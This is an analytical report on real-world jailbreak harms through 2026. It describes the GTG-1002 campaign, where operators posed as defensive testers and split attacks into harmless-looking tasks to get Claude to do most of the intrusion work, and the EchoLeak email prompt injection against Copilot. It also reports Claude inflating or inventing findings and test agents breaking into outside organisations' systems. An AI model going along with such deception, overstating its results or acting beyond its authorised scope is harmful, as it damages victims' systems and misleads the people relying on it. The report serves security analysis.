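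The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. The group's operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. They also used software that divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own. Both methods were familiar from 2023, when ChatGPT users relied on role play, and Kang and colleagues split forbidden requests into innocent parts.

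The deception makes this a jailbreak, since Anthropic had trained Claude not to help with attacks. But it differs from a prompt like DAN because a real security tester may make many of the same requests. They were harmful here because the owners of the systems had not agreed, which Claude had no direct way to check. Anthropic noticed the campaign because it went on for so long, then spent ten days investigating it and banning accounts.

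Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to attack. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, compared with 5 to 20 minutes for the operator.

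Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, number and pattern of the requests. These are reasonable evidence that a program was doing most of the steps, but they don't show how difficult each step was. Choosing a target or building the attack software may have mattered more than thousands of automatic scans. The group also relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, so Claude's main contribution was to run them quickly against many targets at once.

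Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, for instance reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its claims, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside security specialists doubted the account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses or samples of malicious code, that would let others look for the same attackers or check the attribution. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also had an interest in the story, because it used the case to recommend AI for defence. No one has independently confirmed the 80% to 90%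 figure, though none of this shows that the campaign didn't happen.

If the account is broadly right, it is better evidence than any experiment that jailbreaks have become more damaging. The false story led to break-ins, whereas the same story told to ChatGPT in early 2023 would have produced advice that a person then had to follow. It is less clear how much damage the jailbreak added, since a well-funded espionage group could presumably have attacked some of the same organisations by hand.

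### EchoLeak

The closest match to Willison's forecast about email assistants came in June 2025, when the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing an indirect prompt injection and get Copilot to leak information from the employee's messages and files. Unlike Willison's 2023 example, the attack didn't require the employee to click on anything.

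Microsoft classed the flaw as critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. The company was best placed to know what had happened on its servers, but it also had the most to lose from reporting a victim. EchoLeak shows that a single email could have seriously harmed a company using a widely sold assistant, but no losses from it are known.

### What attackers gained

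Threat reports from other companies suggested that jailbreaks were less useful to attackers. Google's threat intelligence group wrote in January 2025 that state-backed hackers had tried publicly available jailbreak prompts on Gemini and failed. They had otherwise used it for research, translation and routine programming. But in November, Google reported that a hacker linked to China had got help Gemini first refused by claiming to be taking part in a hacking competition. OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that the groups it had banned were using its models to speed up familiar methods and had gained no new offensive abilities from them.

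The GTG-1002 case, which Anthropic published a month later, conflicts with OpenAI's conclusion less than it appears to, because the Chinese group also used familiar methods and gained mostly speed and scale. How much that helps depends on what had been limiting attackers. A group with the skill but too few people may benefit a great deal from an agent that only does ordinary things fast. These companies can report only on the accounts they catch, so their reports may miss the attackers who are best at avoiding detection.

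By 2026, there was stronger evidence of serious misuse, but no stronger evidence linking it to jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking hacker used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and had agents rebuild malicious programs whenever security software recognised them. The hacker's methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, and the stolen material included more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Unlike the account of GTG-1002, this one names the malicious programs and cites public research on the same attacker, so outsiders can check part of it.

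Anthropic describes in detail what the hacker in the Russian operation did with Claude, but doesn't describe a jailbreak. The published facts don't show whether Claude refused some requests and then gave in after being told a false story, or treated the work as ordinary programming. In the first case, the damage would count towards the forecast about jailbreaks, while in the second it would show a gap in what the safeguards cover.

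Another group of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that attackers in one break-in stole more than 2,100 access tokens, which work much like passwords, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. An attacker also used one victim's stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack others. Closing accounts is less effective against attackers who use someone else's account.

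Anthropic found no cases of hacking with its Fable and Mythos models, which have stricter filters than the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models used in these cases. That is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 only came out in June 2026, and Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable cases, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. This figure covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, and it doesn't show how many had to jailbreak Claude first or how many of the tools worked.

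Some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 involved neither an outside attacker nor a jailbreak. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. These incidents show what a capable model with tools can do, and they are evidence about developers' control over their own agents. Counting them as jailbreaks would make the 2023 forecast look more accurate than it was.

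### Criminals who don't need a jailbreak

Narayanan and colleagues argued in 2023 that serious criminals would simply use models without safety training. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, found in 2025 that such models were easy to get. Anyone can download a version of Llama 2 that answers everything and run it at home. Another model, WhiteRabbitNeo, is marketed to security teams and writes phishing emails and attack tools on request. The group also found criminals selling services such as FraudGPT and DarkestGPT, whose advertised features included sending emails, checking stolen card numbers and scanning websites for weaknesses.

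A jailbreak would add little damage if these products worked as well as commercial chatbots, but the larger open models, which generally give better results, need more computing power than many criminals have at home. The criminal services can be scams. When Cisco Talos researchers tried to buy access to FraudGPT, the seller gave them a login that didn't work and then asked for cryptocurrency to fix it. Other customers had lost money in the same way. Talos concluded that these problems led many criminals to go back to jailbreaking mainstream models.

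So substitutes weaken the claim that jailbreaks do damage less than Narayanan and colleagues expected, at least for criminals who want a good model and have little money. Cisco Talos doesn't say how many criminals chose each route. It also thinks language models mostly make familiar attacks more efficient and don't necessarily give criminals new weapons.

Another substitute is a commercial model with weaker safeguards. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,500 attacks per model, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on over three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding one at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the same search, FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending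 more than $14,200.

Someone Claude refuses to help can therefore try Grok. When both models can do a task, the damage depends on the weaker safeguards, and an expensive filter on one product mainly sends the attacker to another. But FAR.AI's search used only known techniques, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

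### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

A jailbreak's success rate doesn't measure how much an attacker gains from it. In AgentHarm, a jailbreak raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score from 13.5% to 68.7%, but Mistral Large 2 scored 82.2% on the same tasks without one. An attacker who could use both models therefore gained little on average from jailbreaking Claude.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale intended to measure this difference. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced models. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the scale to CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The Forum's scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and gives each one four scores from 0 to 3.

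| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model helps with attacks about as well as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without being redesigned |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to keep steering the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
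| Ease of discovery | Finding the jailbreak takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The scores for how serious a jailbreak is and how likely people are to use it combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. A jailbreak that gets a model to help flood a website with traffic, for example, may score 0 for gain because criminals can already buy that service. The Forum says a jailbreak with a score of 0 may still need fixing through a company's ordinary procedures.

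The draft closely resembles one that Anthropic published in July after the suspension of Fable 5. In that version, scoring stops if the capability gain is zero. Otherwise the four scores add up to a level from 1 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would rate as severe because it would have given the attacker access to something new and very dangerous. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the jailbreak rates zero because every security scanner already detects it, though a count of successes would treat the two cases as equal.

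The moving baseline can also hide an increase in the total danger. If several companies release models that anyone can jailbreak into doing the same dangerous thing, each jailbreak adds little to what the others already offer, so each could score low. Ratings from different years will be hard to compare too, because a jailbreak that scores 3 in 2026 might score 0 in 2028. A falling average could mean that safeguards had improved or that attackers already had better tools.

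The scale rates a technique, not the damage someone did with it. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data or actions the model set off. These consequences depend heavily on what a company has connected to the model, which none of the four scores directly measures. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.
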